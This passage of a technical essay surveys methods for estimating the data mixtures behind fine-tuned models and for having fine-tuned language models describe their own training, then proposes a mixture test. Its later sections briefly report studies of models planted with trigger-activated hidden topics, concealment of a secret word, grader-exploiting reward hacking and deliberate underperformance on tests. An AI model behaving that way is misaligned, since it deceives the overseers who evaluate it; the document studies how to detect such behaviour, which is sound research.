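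The most likely explanation for the difference is the reference data. Luo and colleagues also trained their classifier on SlimPajama, but applied it to models whose developers had prepared their web pages differently. A classifier that relies on one developer's line breaks can easily mislabel another's pages. When Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, another collection of filtered web pages, its accuracy was 87.4%. After they removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting, a newly trained classifier's accuracy was only 72.4%. Mansour and Heckel also trained on 160 million tokens (words or parts of words) per source, while Luo and colleagues used 5,000 documents.

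So C4 and Common Crawl can be told apart under good conditions, and the collapse shows that one classifier failed, not that every method would. The same could happen with art styles. A classifier trained on high-resolution scans of two painters' work might separate them by canvas texture, then fail on generated pictures that don't reproduce it.

### Planted mixtures and prompts

Luo and colleagues also trained three copies of GPT-2 on mixtures they chose themselves. They listed C4 and Common Crawl separately in this experiment, and used the same classifier and confusion matrix for all three models.

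| Mixture | Largest shares | LLMSurgeon | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | Common Crawl 45%, C4 30% | 87.5% | 53.6% |
| Balanced | Common Crawl, C4 and books, 20% each | 75.6% | 82.9% |
| Book-heavy | Books 70% | 50.2% | 44.3% |

If all seven categories were scored separately, the web-heavy result is further evidence that C4 and Common Crawl can be told apart, because neither estimate can be off by more than 12.5 points. For the balanced mixture, though, guessing equal shares would have been more accurate than using LLMSurgeon.

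The book-heavy result is the most surprising. An overlap of 50.2% means that LLMSurgeon estimated the share of books at between 20% and 50%, when it was 70%. Luo and colleagues attribute this to overlap between categories and a less stable calculation. But the confusion matrix was the same for all three models, so the matrix alone can't explain the difference. A category that the classifier often misclassifies causes more error when it makes up most of the data, and the model may also have generated a smaller share of books than it was trained on.

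Luo and colleagues also replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of GPT-2's training text with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for studying toxic language. LLMSurgeon estimated 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The estimates are in the right order and the errors are small, but all three are two to three percentage points too high. Testing a model trained on no toxic text would have helped, because if LLMSurgeon estimated 2% or 3% for that model, an auditor couldn't treat a low estimate as proof that toxic text was present. Luo and colleagues report these results as accuracies of 97% to 98%, but always guessing 10% would average 95% on the same measure.

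The choice of prompts can matter more than any of this:

| Prompt style | OLMo-1B | LLaMA-1-7B | Amber-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 94.5% | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Conversational | 85.2% | 85.7% | 92.4% |
| Expository | 22.7% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| Coding | 22.7% | 66.7% | 36.8% |

Coding prompts presumably make a model write more code, whatever its training mixture. Expository prompts, which ask for explanatory text, worked well for two models and failed completely for OLMo-1B. Luo and colleagues prefer neutral prompts, but these were 13 points worse than conversational ones for Amber, which someone studying a model with an unknown mixture couldn't have discovered. To check that they hadn't tailored their choices to the known answers, they settled those choices using older OLMo models and then tested OLMo-3. The overlap was 86.4%, compared with 76.9% for guessing "web pages only".

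### Reading the mixture from the weights

WARP (Huang et al., July 2026) examines the model's weights instead of prompting it. It needs the base model, the fine-tuned model, and labelled examples from the same source as the training data. Anyone who downloads an adapter usually has both models.

Fine-tuning moves the weights from a starting point, θ_base, to an end point, θ_ref. Publishers rarely release the points in between, so WARP makes substitutes by blending the two:

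θₜ = (1 − αₜ)θ_base + αₜθ_ref,

where αₜ rises from near 0 to near 1 in 15 steps. At each step, WARP takes 2,500 labelled examples, with equal numbers from each category, and calculates how training on each one would move the weights. This is the negative gradient, −g. It then measures how far that movement points towards the fine-tuned model:

score = ⟨−g, v⟩ / ‖v‖, with v = θ_ref − θₜ.

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large and positive when two directions agree. If fine-tuning used many sports reports, a new sports report should tend to push the weights in the direction they moved. WARP rescales the scores at each step to run from 0 to 1 and averages them by category, which gives a table with one row per category and 15 columns.

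There are two ways to turn this table into shares. The simpler method averages each row and applies softmax to the averages, which makes the shares proportional to exp(average/τ). The result depends heavily on the constant τ. With averages of 0.6 and 0.4, the shares are 55% and 45% for τ = 1, 69% and 31% for τ = 0.25, and 88% and 12% for τ = 0.1. The second method trains a small neural network on the tables of other models whose mixtures are known.

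Huang and colleagues tested both on BERT and GPT-2, using their 40 random mixtures per dataset. The trained network did best, with an average MAE of 0.046 on BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for equal shares. Converting the MAE to overlap makes the datasets comparable:

| Dataset | Categories | Equal shares | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
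| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Yelp (star ratings of reviews) | 5 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Yahoo (question topics) | 10 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

On GPT-2, WARP was only slightly better than assuming equal shares for Yelp and Yahoo. BERT's best result was on the same Yelp reviews, so the similarity between four-star and five-star reviews does not by itself explain GPT-2's weak result there. How separable two categories are depends on the model as well as the data. The training task may matter too. Huang and colleagues write the training loss with a label for each example, which suggests that the models learned to predict the labels. A model that does this learns quite directly how common each star rating is, whereas an image generator does not output labels.

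Several versions of WARP did worse than assuming equal shares. On GPT-2, blending the weights along an arc instead of a straight line gave an average MAE of 0.264 with softmax and 0.172 with the trained network. On BERT, softmax had an MAE of 0.214 when it used real intermediate models instead of blends, so more faithful data made the estimate worse. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because real training paths are noisier than the blends, which may be right.

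Their results don't support their further claim that softmax beats all the simpler methods. On BERT, its best score was 0.086 (lower is better), while adding up membership tests on single examples gave 0.063. On GPT-2 with AG News, softmax was slightly better than equal shares after nine rounds of training (0.175 against 0.179) but worse after 12 and 18. The evidence for recovering mixtures from weights therefore comes mainly from the trained network, which needs dozens of models with known mixtures.

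### Choosing aspects for an explanation test

Chen and colleagues require that the data within each category of a mixture be consistent and that the categories differ enough from one another. Aspects in an explanation test need the same properties, and testers should report how well the aspects meet these requirements. For each pair of styles, a tester could fine-tune one model on each style, train a classifier to tell the two models' pictures apart, and publish the classifier's two rates, a and b. Readers could then calculate 1/(a − b) to see how much that pair magnifies errors.

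For FineXL's vectors, the angle between two styles plays a similar role. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of c, noise in the measured change affects each coefficient 1/√(1 − c²) times as much as it would if the vectors were at right angles. In the earlier worked example, "vivid" and "abstract" had a similarity of 0.24, which gives a factor of 1.03, while "vivid" and "vibrant" had a similarity of 0.96, which gives 3.6. FineXL avoids this instability by dropping one of two overlapping concepts, but then it can't tell them apart and would describe a half-vivid, half-vibrant model as simply vivid.

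A fair test should include some pairs of styles that are hard to tell apart. A tester could sort all possible pairs by similarity, then draw some from the top, middle and bottom of the list. With only two or three pairs per dataset, as Wang and Gao probably had, a high score might just mean that the chosen styles happened to be very different.

If no method can separate two aspects, the test should merge them. One classifier's failure isn't enough evidence for merging, as C4 and Common Crawl show, so testers should try the strongest classifier they can train on matching data. They should also check whether people can tell the aspects apart. Two machine learning researchers distinguished C4 from FineWeb with 63% accuracy, compared with 88% for Mansour and Heckel's classifier. An estimator can use a difference that people can't see, but an explanation in words can hardly describe it to them.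 For such a pair, testers could reasonably keep the aspects separate when scoring estimators and merge them when scoring explanations.

Categories have to be merged before anyone sees the results, because merging can only raise the overlap or leave it unchanged. Pythia-12B's 17 categories include biomedical research papers, their abstracts and descriptions of health research grants. LLMSurgeon put far too little weight on the papers and far too much on the grants. Treating all three as one category would raise its overlap from 66% to 73% without changing the estimate, while the overlap for a guess of equal shares would stay at about 52%. The higher score is legitimate for someone who only wants to know how much biomedical text the model learned from, but that total is easier to estimate than the three separate shares.

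Testers could also run an estimator on the same models that the explanations describe. If the estimator reached an overlap of 0.95 and the explanation only 0.60, the explanation would have missed available evidence. If both scored 0.60, testers couldn't tell whether the aspects were inseparable or both methods were poor.

### Aspects that aren't on the list

An estimator with a fixed list can't discover an aspect that the list leaves out. Suppose a model's pictures are 50% vivid, 30% abstract and 20% gloomy, but the list contains only "vivid" and "abstract". The classifier answers "vivid" for 90% of the vivid pictures, 20% of the abstract ones and, having no better option, half of the gloomy ones. Its average is

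0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.61,

which leads to an estimate of (0.61 − 0.20)/0.70, or 59% vivid and 41% abstract. These shares reproduce the observed average exactly, so the calculation gives no warning that anything is missing. The same can happen with longer lists, because an estimate with as many shares as the classifier has answers can often fit the observations perfectly.

Hayase and colleagues tested the effect of missing categories by leaving between 1 and 50 of 112 languages off their list. The errors for the remaining languages grew as the missing share increased, but stayed well below those of random guesses. Including categories that are absent from the training data may do less harm than omitting ones that are present. Mansour and Heckel used a list of seven sources on a model trained on only four of them, and almost none of its texts were assigned to arXiv or Stack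 Exchange, two of the three absent sources. Some Common Crawl texts were assigned to the third, C4, which was the only absent source that closely resembled one in the training data.

An explanation in words has no such list, so it can mention gloom even if nobody thought of it beforehand. A tester could then collect gloomy pictures, add gloom to the classifier as a category and estimate its share. This would use the explanation to find new aspects and the classifier to measure their shares more reliably, but only for aspects that the explanation had already found.

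## Do descriptions of fine-tuned language models recover several aspects at once?

Unlike most image generators, a fine-tuned language model can write an explanation of itself. Between October 2025 and October 2026, five groups tested ways of describing in words how fine-tuning had changed a language model. None of them varied the shares of several planted aspects and then scored whether the descriptions got those shares right. Some came close in one respect, and their results suggest what difficulties such a test would face.

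### One topic per model

A fine-tuned model that is simply asked what it was trained on usually gives a poor answer. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train an adapter to improve it. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with many fine-tuned versions M₁ to Mₙ of one base model, each with a known description yᵢ. They then train a single extra LoRA adapter, A, so that every version with A added answers the same question q with its own description:

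minimise (1/n) Σ loss(Mᵢ + A; question q, answer yᵢ).

The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the words of the correct description. Since the question never changes, the only information about the right answer is in how fine-tuning changed the weights. Goel and colleagues test the adapter by adding it to fine-tuned models that were not used to train it.

In one test, each model had a hidden topic, such as American basketball, which it brought up only if the user's message began with a particular code. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of these models, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100. A judge rated how similar the reported topic was to the true one from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the adapter averaged 4.76. Without the adapter, the models scored 1.21 when asked the same question. Another language model, which guessed the topic from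 the answers to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38.

In the other test, each model was fine-tuned on 100 news stories that all expanded one headline without containing it. The adapter had to report the headline, and its average score was 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. A headline can contain several details, such as a boat race, a city and a festival, but every story was meant to cover all of them, so each had an equal share.

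The adapters did not transfer between the two tests. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter trained on topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and the one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of five base models. They note that fine-tuned models in real use often combine many changes, and they expect larger and more varied training sets to help. For mixtures, the failure to transfer is more informative than the high scores, because training an adapter to name one topic does not train it to name two or to say how much of each there is.

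### Diluting the fine-tuning data

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did vary a share. They compare *activations*, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token as it processes a text. They run the base model and the personalised model on the same 10,000 passages of unrelated text and subtract one set of middle-layer activations from the other at each of the first five tokens. Averaging over the passages gives one vector per position:

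δⱼ = average of (personalised activation − base activation) at token j.

This resembles FineXL's vector V, which averages the differences between pictures. Minder and colleagues turn δⱼ into words in two ways. They insert it into a short prompt and record which words the model predicts next. They also add a multiple of it to the personalised model's activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever it learned in fine-tuning. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

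An agent built on GPT-5 receives these words and texts, can send a few prompts to both models, and writes a description of what the fine-tuning was for. Another language model grades the description from 1 to 5, using a separate rubric for each kind of model. For models trained on false facts, naming the general topic earns a 2, and higher grades require specific facts, such as the wrong oven temperature. With five prompts, the agent scored at least 2 for 91% of the 33 models and at least 4 for 30%. Without the activation differences, an agent with 50 prompts scored at least 2 for only 39% and at least 4 for only 1%. The differences therefore helped greatly, but they revealed the broad subject more often than the details.

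Minder and colleagues then kept the 40,000 documents with false facts and mixed in up to 80,000 unrelated web documents, which lowered the share of documents with false facts from 100% to as little as 33%. Adding only 4,000 documents (a share of 91%) already made the traces much weaker, and on Llama 3.2 1B they fell to the baseline. At a share of 50%, no agent's average grade was above 2.

If base data weaken the traces as web text did, they pose a serious problem for a mixture test. Two mixtures in the six-mixture lattice combine one aspect with an equal amount of base data, and an agent that relied on δⱼ could easily miss the aspect in both.

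The traces weakened without a proportional drop in what the models had learned. Minder and colleagues' score for how firmly each model had absorbed the false facts fell noticeably on Llama 3.2 1B but much less on Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma3 1B. Their explanation is that when all the training documents share a subject, a model can improve its predictions through a constant bias towards that subject, even in unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the personalised model's activations that lay along δⱼ with the corresponding part of the base model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse on all three models, while predictions of ordinary web text improved on two. The bias is less useful once the training data include other subjects, so it can shrink much faster than the planted share. Using the length of δⱼ as the measure would then underestimate the share of diluted aspects.

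The diluted models also trained on up to three times as many documents, so the experiment changed both the mixture and the total number of documents. A mixture test should keep the total constant, although the number of documents for each aspect will then fall with its share.

Minder and colleagues also compared some of the fine-tuned models with versions that had not yet had general training as a chat assistant, so the difference included both the chat training and the false facts. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before, and Minder and colleagues conclude that the narrow fine-tuning overpowers any trace of the chat training. The rubric gave no credit for noticing the chat training, so an agent could leave it out without losing marks.

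### Does a sum of changes read as a sum?

Suppose that training on one trait alone changes a model's activations by a, and training on another changes them by b. If the changes add together, training on both will change the activations by roughly pa + rb, where p and r reflect the traits' shares of the training mixture. A description can convey p and r only if it mentions both traits and emphasises them according to p and r. This is a form of *compositionality*, meaning that the description of a combination follows from the descriptions of its parts. If the description of 0.5a + 0.5b named some third thing, readers couldn't recover the shares.

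*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests for compositionality. A natural language autoencoder consists of a verbaliser, which turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Both are trained to make the reconstruction point in the same direction as the original activation, so training doesn't require correct descriptions.

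The test used word analogies. For example, one can take the activation for "king", subtract the one for "man", add the one for "woman", and check whether the verbaliser's text contains "queen". Over 30,176 combinations, the texts contained the target word 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, when the activations came from the words' own positions. They almost never contained the subtracted word. The combined vector still produced the target 77% to 82% of the time in analogies where the activation for the added word alone ("woman" in the example) never did, so association with that word doesn't explain the result.

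This is good evidence that the texts follow addition and subtraction, but it is less encouraging for recovering mixtures. The texts named one of the added words in 27% to 34% of cases and the other in 45% to 78%, both less often than the target. Texts that contained neither added word named the target even more often, in 91% to 95% of cases. So the verbaliser often merged the parts into a single new concept. "Queen" is the right answer to an analogy, but a tester who had planted "royal" and "female" would want to read both words. Likewise, a model trained half on formal answers and half on talk of sailing might be described as "a naval officer".

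The analogies also used only weights of plus or minus one. Blasi Núñez and colleagues didn't compare 0.7a + 0.3b with 0.3a + 0.7b, so their results support reading whether a component is present and what sign it has, but not how large its weight is.

Part of the amount is lost before the verbaliser starts. The method rescales every activation or difference h to the same length:

N(h) = √d · h/‖h‖,

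where d is the number of entries in h. Suppose the mixtures (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) change the activations by 0.5a + 0.5b and 0.25a + 0.25b. These vectors have the same direction and differ only in length, so they are identical after rescaling, and the verbaliser can't describe them differently. At best, its text could convey the ratio of the two traits. A tester who also wanted the share of base data would have to record ‖h‖ before rescaling and calibrate it on models with known mixtures.

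Blasi Núñez and colleagues also described models trained to hide a secret word while giving hints about it, so each model had learned both a word and a habit of concealment. For most base models, the texts that revealed the word came from different token positions than the texts that mentioned concealment. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that the texts are so short that a dominant concept can crowd out another. If so, a text about a model trained on a 60 to 40 mixture might name only the larger trait.

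Counting mentions over many texts might solve this, but the counts also depend on how the verbaliser was trained. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained it further with a reward for naming the secret word, mentions of the word in texts about Qwen2.5-7B rose by 26 percentage points, while mentions of concealment fell by nine. For Gemma-3-12B, both rose. Some words, such as "book" and "song", also appeared in texts about models unrelated to them. A tester would therefore need to compare each count with counts for other fine-tuned models before treating it as an amount.

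### Many behaviours in one model

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach of Goel and colleagues to larger models and eight kinds of planted behaviour, and adds a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. On a benchmark of 56 models with one hidden behaviour each, an agent using the adapter had a success rate of 59%, against 53% for the next-best tool. The agent made ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success.

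They also tried the adapter on a model with 52 known behaviours, which its makers had trained to exploit the biases of an automatic grader. Across 100 general questions, the model's answers described 16 of the behaviours with the adapter and two without it. Completeness with the adapter was 31%, which is respectable for an adapter trained to describe only one behaviour per model. The count doesn't include false descriptions, so it doesn't measure soundness. The answers never described the aim that connected the behaviours, which was to get high scores from the grader.

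Some of the adapter's training data are very close to a mixture design. Shenoy and colleagues planted 56 harmful behaviours, one per model, and mixed most of them with harmless quirks and ordinary answers. Each row of the table covers 14 models:

| Harmful behaviour | Harmless quirks | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 25% |
| 38% | 37% (one quirk) | 25% |
| 25% | 25% (one quirk) | 50% |
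| 25% | 50% (two quirks) | 25% |

The third row has the weak mixture, with a quarter of each aspect and half ordinary data. But every model had a different harmful behaviour, so a behaviour could be reported because it was easy to report rather than because of its share of the data. The judge was also too lenient to score amounts. It gave only a yes or no for whether a report described the same kind of behaviour, and its instructions count "I have issues with response length" as a match for a model that writes overlong answers, although the same words could describe answers that are too short.

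The models could still be useful, because Shenoy and colleagues have released them along with the datasets and adapters. The adapter behind their main results was not trained on these 56 models, so a tester could apply it to all of them and compare how often it reports the harmful behaviour at shares of 75%, 38% and 25%. With 14 models per group, only a large effect would be detectable, but this would be an easy first test of whether reports depend on shares at all.

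A different problem is that a model can fail to show a quirk that appears in only a very small share of its training examples. In another group of datasets, 6% to 15% of the examples contained a quirk, and some of the resulting models never showed it when tested, so it was part of their training mixture but not of their effective mixture.

The wording of the question matters too. The UK's AI Security Institute built a model that deliberately underperforms on certain tests and also has decoy behaviours. The adapter often reported the decoys alongside the underperformance or instead of it, especially when asked about quirks in general. It claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33% of its responses on this model and a similar one, but also in 16% of its responses on comparable models without that behaviour.

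### Words with a fixed meaning

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) come closest to scoring amounts expressed in words. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face and measured how fine-tuning had changed each one's willingness to help with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. A language model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and the change in a category's average determined the correct label. Changes smaller than 0.08 counted as "largely unchanged", those from 0.08 up to 0.60 as "slightly" safer or riskier, and larger ones as "substantially" safer or riskier.

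Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters to make the models report these labels. "Slightly" therefore has a fixed numerical range, and converting it requires no guess about its meaning. However, the range is wide enough that changes of 0.08 and 0.59 are both labelled "slightly", although the second is more than seven times as large.

The adapters learned the labels only moderately well. The table shows how often their new type of adapter chose the right one of the five, compared with always giving the most common label in the training data:

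| Test | Qwen3-14B, adapter | Qwen3-14B, common label | Gemma3-12B, adapter | Gemma3-12B, common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 70% | 65% | 57% | 54% |
| Familiar models, new categories | 57% | 44% | 50% | 45% |
| New models, new categories | 54% | 48% | 51% | 51% |

On Gemma3-12B, the adapter was no better than this uninformed guess when both the model and the category were new. The labels may be part of the problem. The political persuasion category has only 20 prompts, so if one answer's rating changes by two points, the average moves by 0.10 and "largely unchanged" becomes "slightly riskier" or "slightly safer". Three of the four categories reserved for testing have 35 prompts or fewer.

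The 13 changes aren't a mixture, since nobody planted them and they don't sum to one. Each question names its category, so the adapter isn't tested on finding aspects unprompted. The changes may also be closely related, because fine-tuning that weakens refusals in general would make a model riskier in most categories. But the correct labels come from measured behaviour, as an effective mixture does.

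Yoshida and colleagues also had the models write longer reports, which a judge scored separately for coverage and precision. Coverage corresponds to completeness and precision to soundness, and a mixture test could also score the two separately.

The table shows how close each test came to a mixture test:

| Test | Aspects per model | Were shares varied? | How the text was scored |
|---|---|---|---|
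| Goel and colleagues | One topic or headline | No | Similarity, 1 to 5 |
| Minder and colleagues | Usually one subject, sometimes with several facts | Yes, by adding web text | Rubric, 1 to 5 |
| Blasi Núñez and colleagues | A secret word and its concealment | No | Mentions of target words, or a rubric |
| Shenoy and colleagues | One to three, and 52 in one model | In some training data, but not scored | Match or no match |
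| Yoshida and colleagues | 13 measured changes, none planted | No | Five labels, or coverage and precision |

### A six-mixture test with two traits

A tester could apply Wang and Gao's design to a language model. The two traits should be easy to detect and almost absent from the base model's answers. For example, one trait could be comparing things to cooking, and the other could be opening answers with an invented weather report.

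The tester collects 2,000 everyday questions and has the base model answer each one three times: once with an instruction to use cooking comparisons, once with an instruction to open with the weather, and once with no instruction, which gives the base data. The tester discards any question where an answer lacks the trait it was meant to show or mentions the instruction, then removes the instructions from the rest. For each mixture, the tester picks one of the three answers to every question at random, in the chosen proportions. All the models train on the same questions for the same number of steps, and neither trait is tied to a subject.

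If each of the three components can make up none, half or all of the mixture, there are six possible mixtures, each requiring one model. Adding (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) would cover mixtures that contain all three components. The test should include many pairs of traits. With 51 pairs, the number suggested earlier for comparing two fairly similar methods, the nine mixtures require 459 models. Training that many image generators would be expensive, but Goel and colleagues fine-tuned more than ten times as many small adapters for their hidden-topic test alone.

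**What to measure.** Each finished model answers 400 new questions, and the tester counts the answers that show only the cooking trait, only the weather trait, both or neither. These four counts are more informative than the effective mixture, which divides the answers showing both traits equally between the two. For example, if each trait appears independently in half of the answers, a quarter show both traits and a quarter show neither, so the effective mixture is (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). A model that shows each trait in 37.5% of its answers but never combines them has the same effective mixture.

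Every model should get the same main question, which shouldn't name the traits: "How do your answers differ from those of the model you were trained from, and how often does each difference appear?" Follow-up questions can then cover, separately, the share of answers with cooking comparisons, with weather reports, and with a decoy that nobody planted, such as sports comparisons. A model that reports the decoy as often as the real traits is probably just agreeing with the question.

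The tester should evaluate adapters trained to report one behaviour both as they are and after further training on models with two traits in known amounts. That training must not include the traits used in the test. The tester should also give an agent that reads activation differences the lengths of those differences, and sample many texts from a verbaliser to count how often each trait comes up. The tester can convert these lengths and counts into shares by calibrating them on other pairs of traits.

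The tester scores open answers once for the traits they name, covering both soundness and completeness, and once for the amounts they give. To score the amounts, the tester calculates their overlap with the training mixture and with the effective mixture, and reports both alongside the overlap that equal shares would get.

Every method should also have to beat simple counting, in which a language model reads 100 of the personalised model's answers and counts the cooking comparisons. If the true share is one half, the standard error of the estimated share is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or five percentage points. Methods that read weights or activations can hardly improve on that when ordinary answers show the traits. They could do better than counting in a harder version, where both traits appear only after a secret phrase, as in the test by Goel and colleagues. Ordinary answers would then reveal nothing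 about the mixture, and the tester would use the phrase to measure the effective mixture.

The design also works for assistants that learn a user's taste from choices between two answers. Here the tester plants weights instead of shares. A simulated user chooses answer 1 over answer 2 with probability

1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)),

where x₁ is 1 if only answer 1 has a cooking comparison, −1 if only answer 2 has one, and 0 otherwise. The value x₂ does the same for weather reports. With weights of 2 for cooking and 1 for weather, the user chooses a cooking answer over a weather answer 73% of the time. Weights of 1 and 0.5 have the same ratio but lower the figure to 62%, so the overall size of the weights matters in the way that the share of base data does in a mixture. A description of the trained assistant should convey both the ratio and the size. The tester can check this by using the described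 weights to predict new choices and comparing the predictions with what the simulated user chooses.
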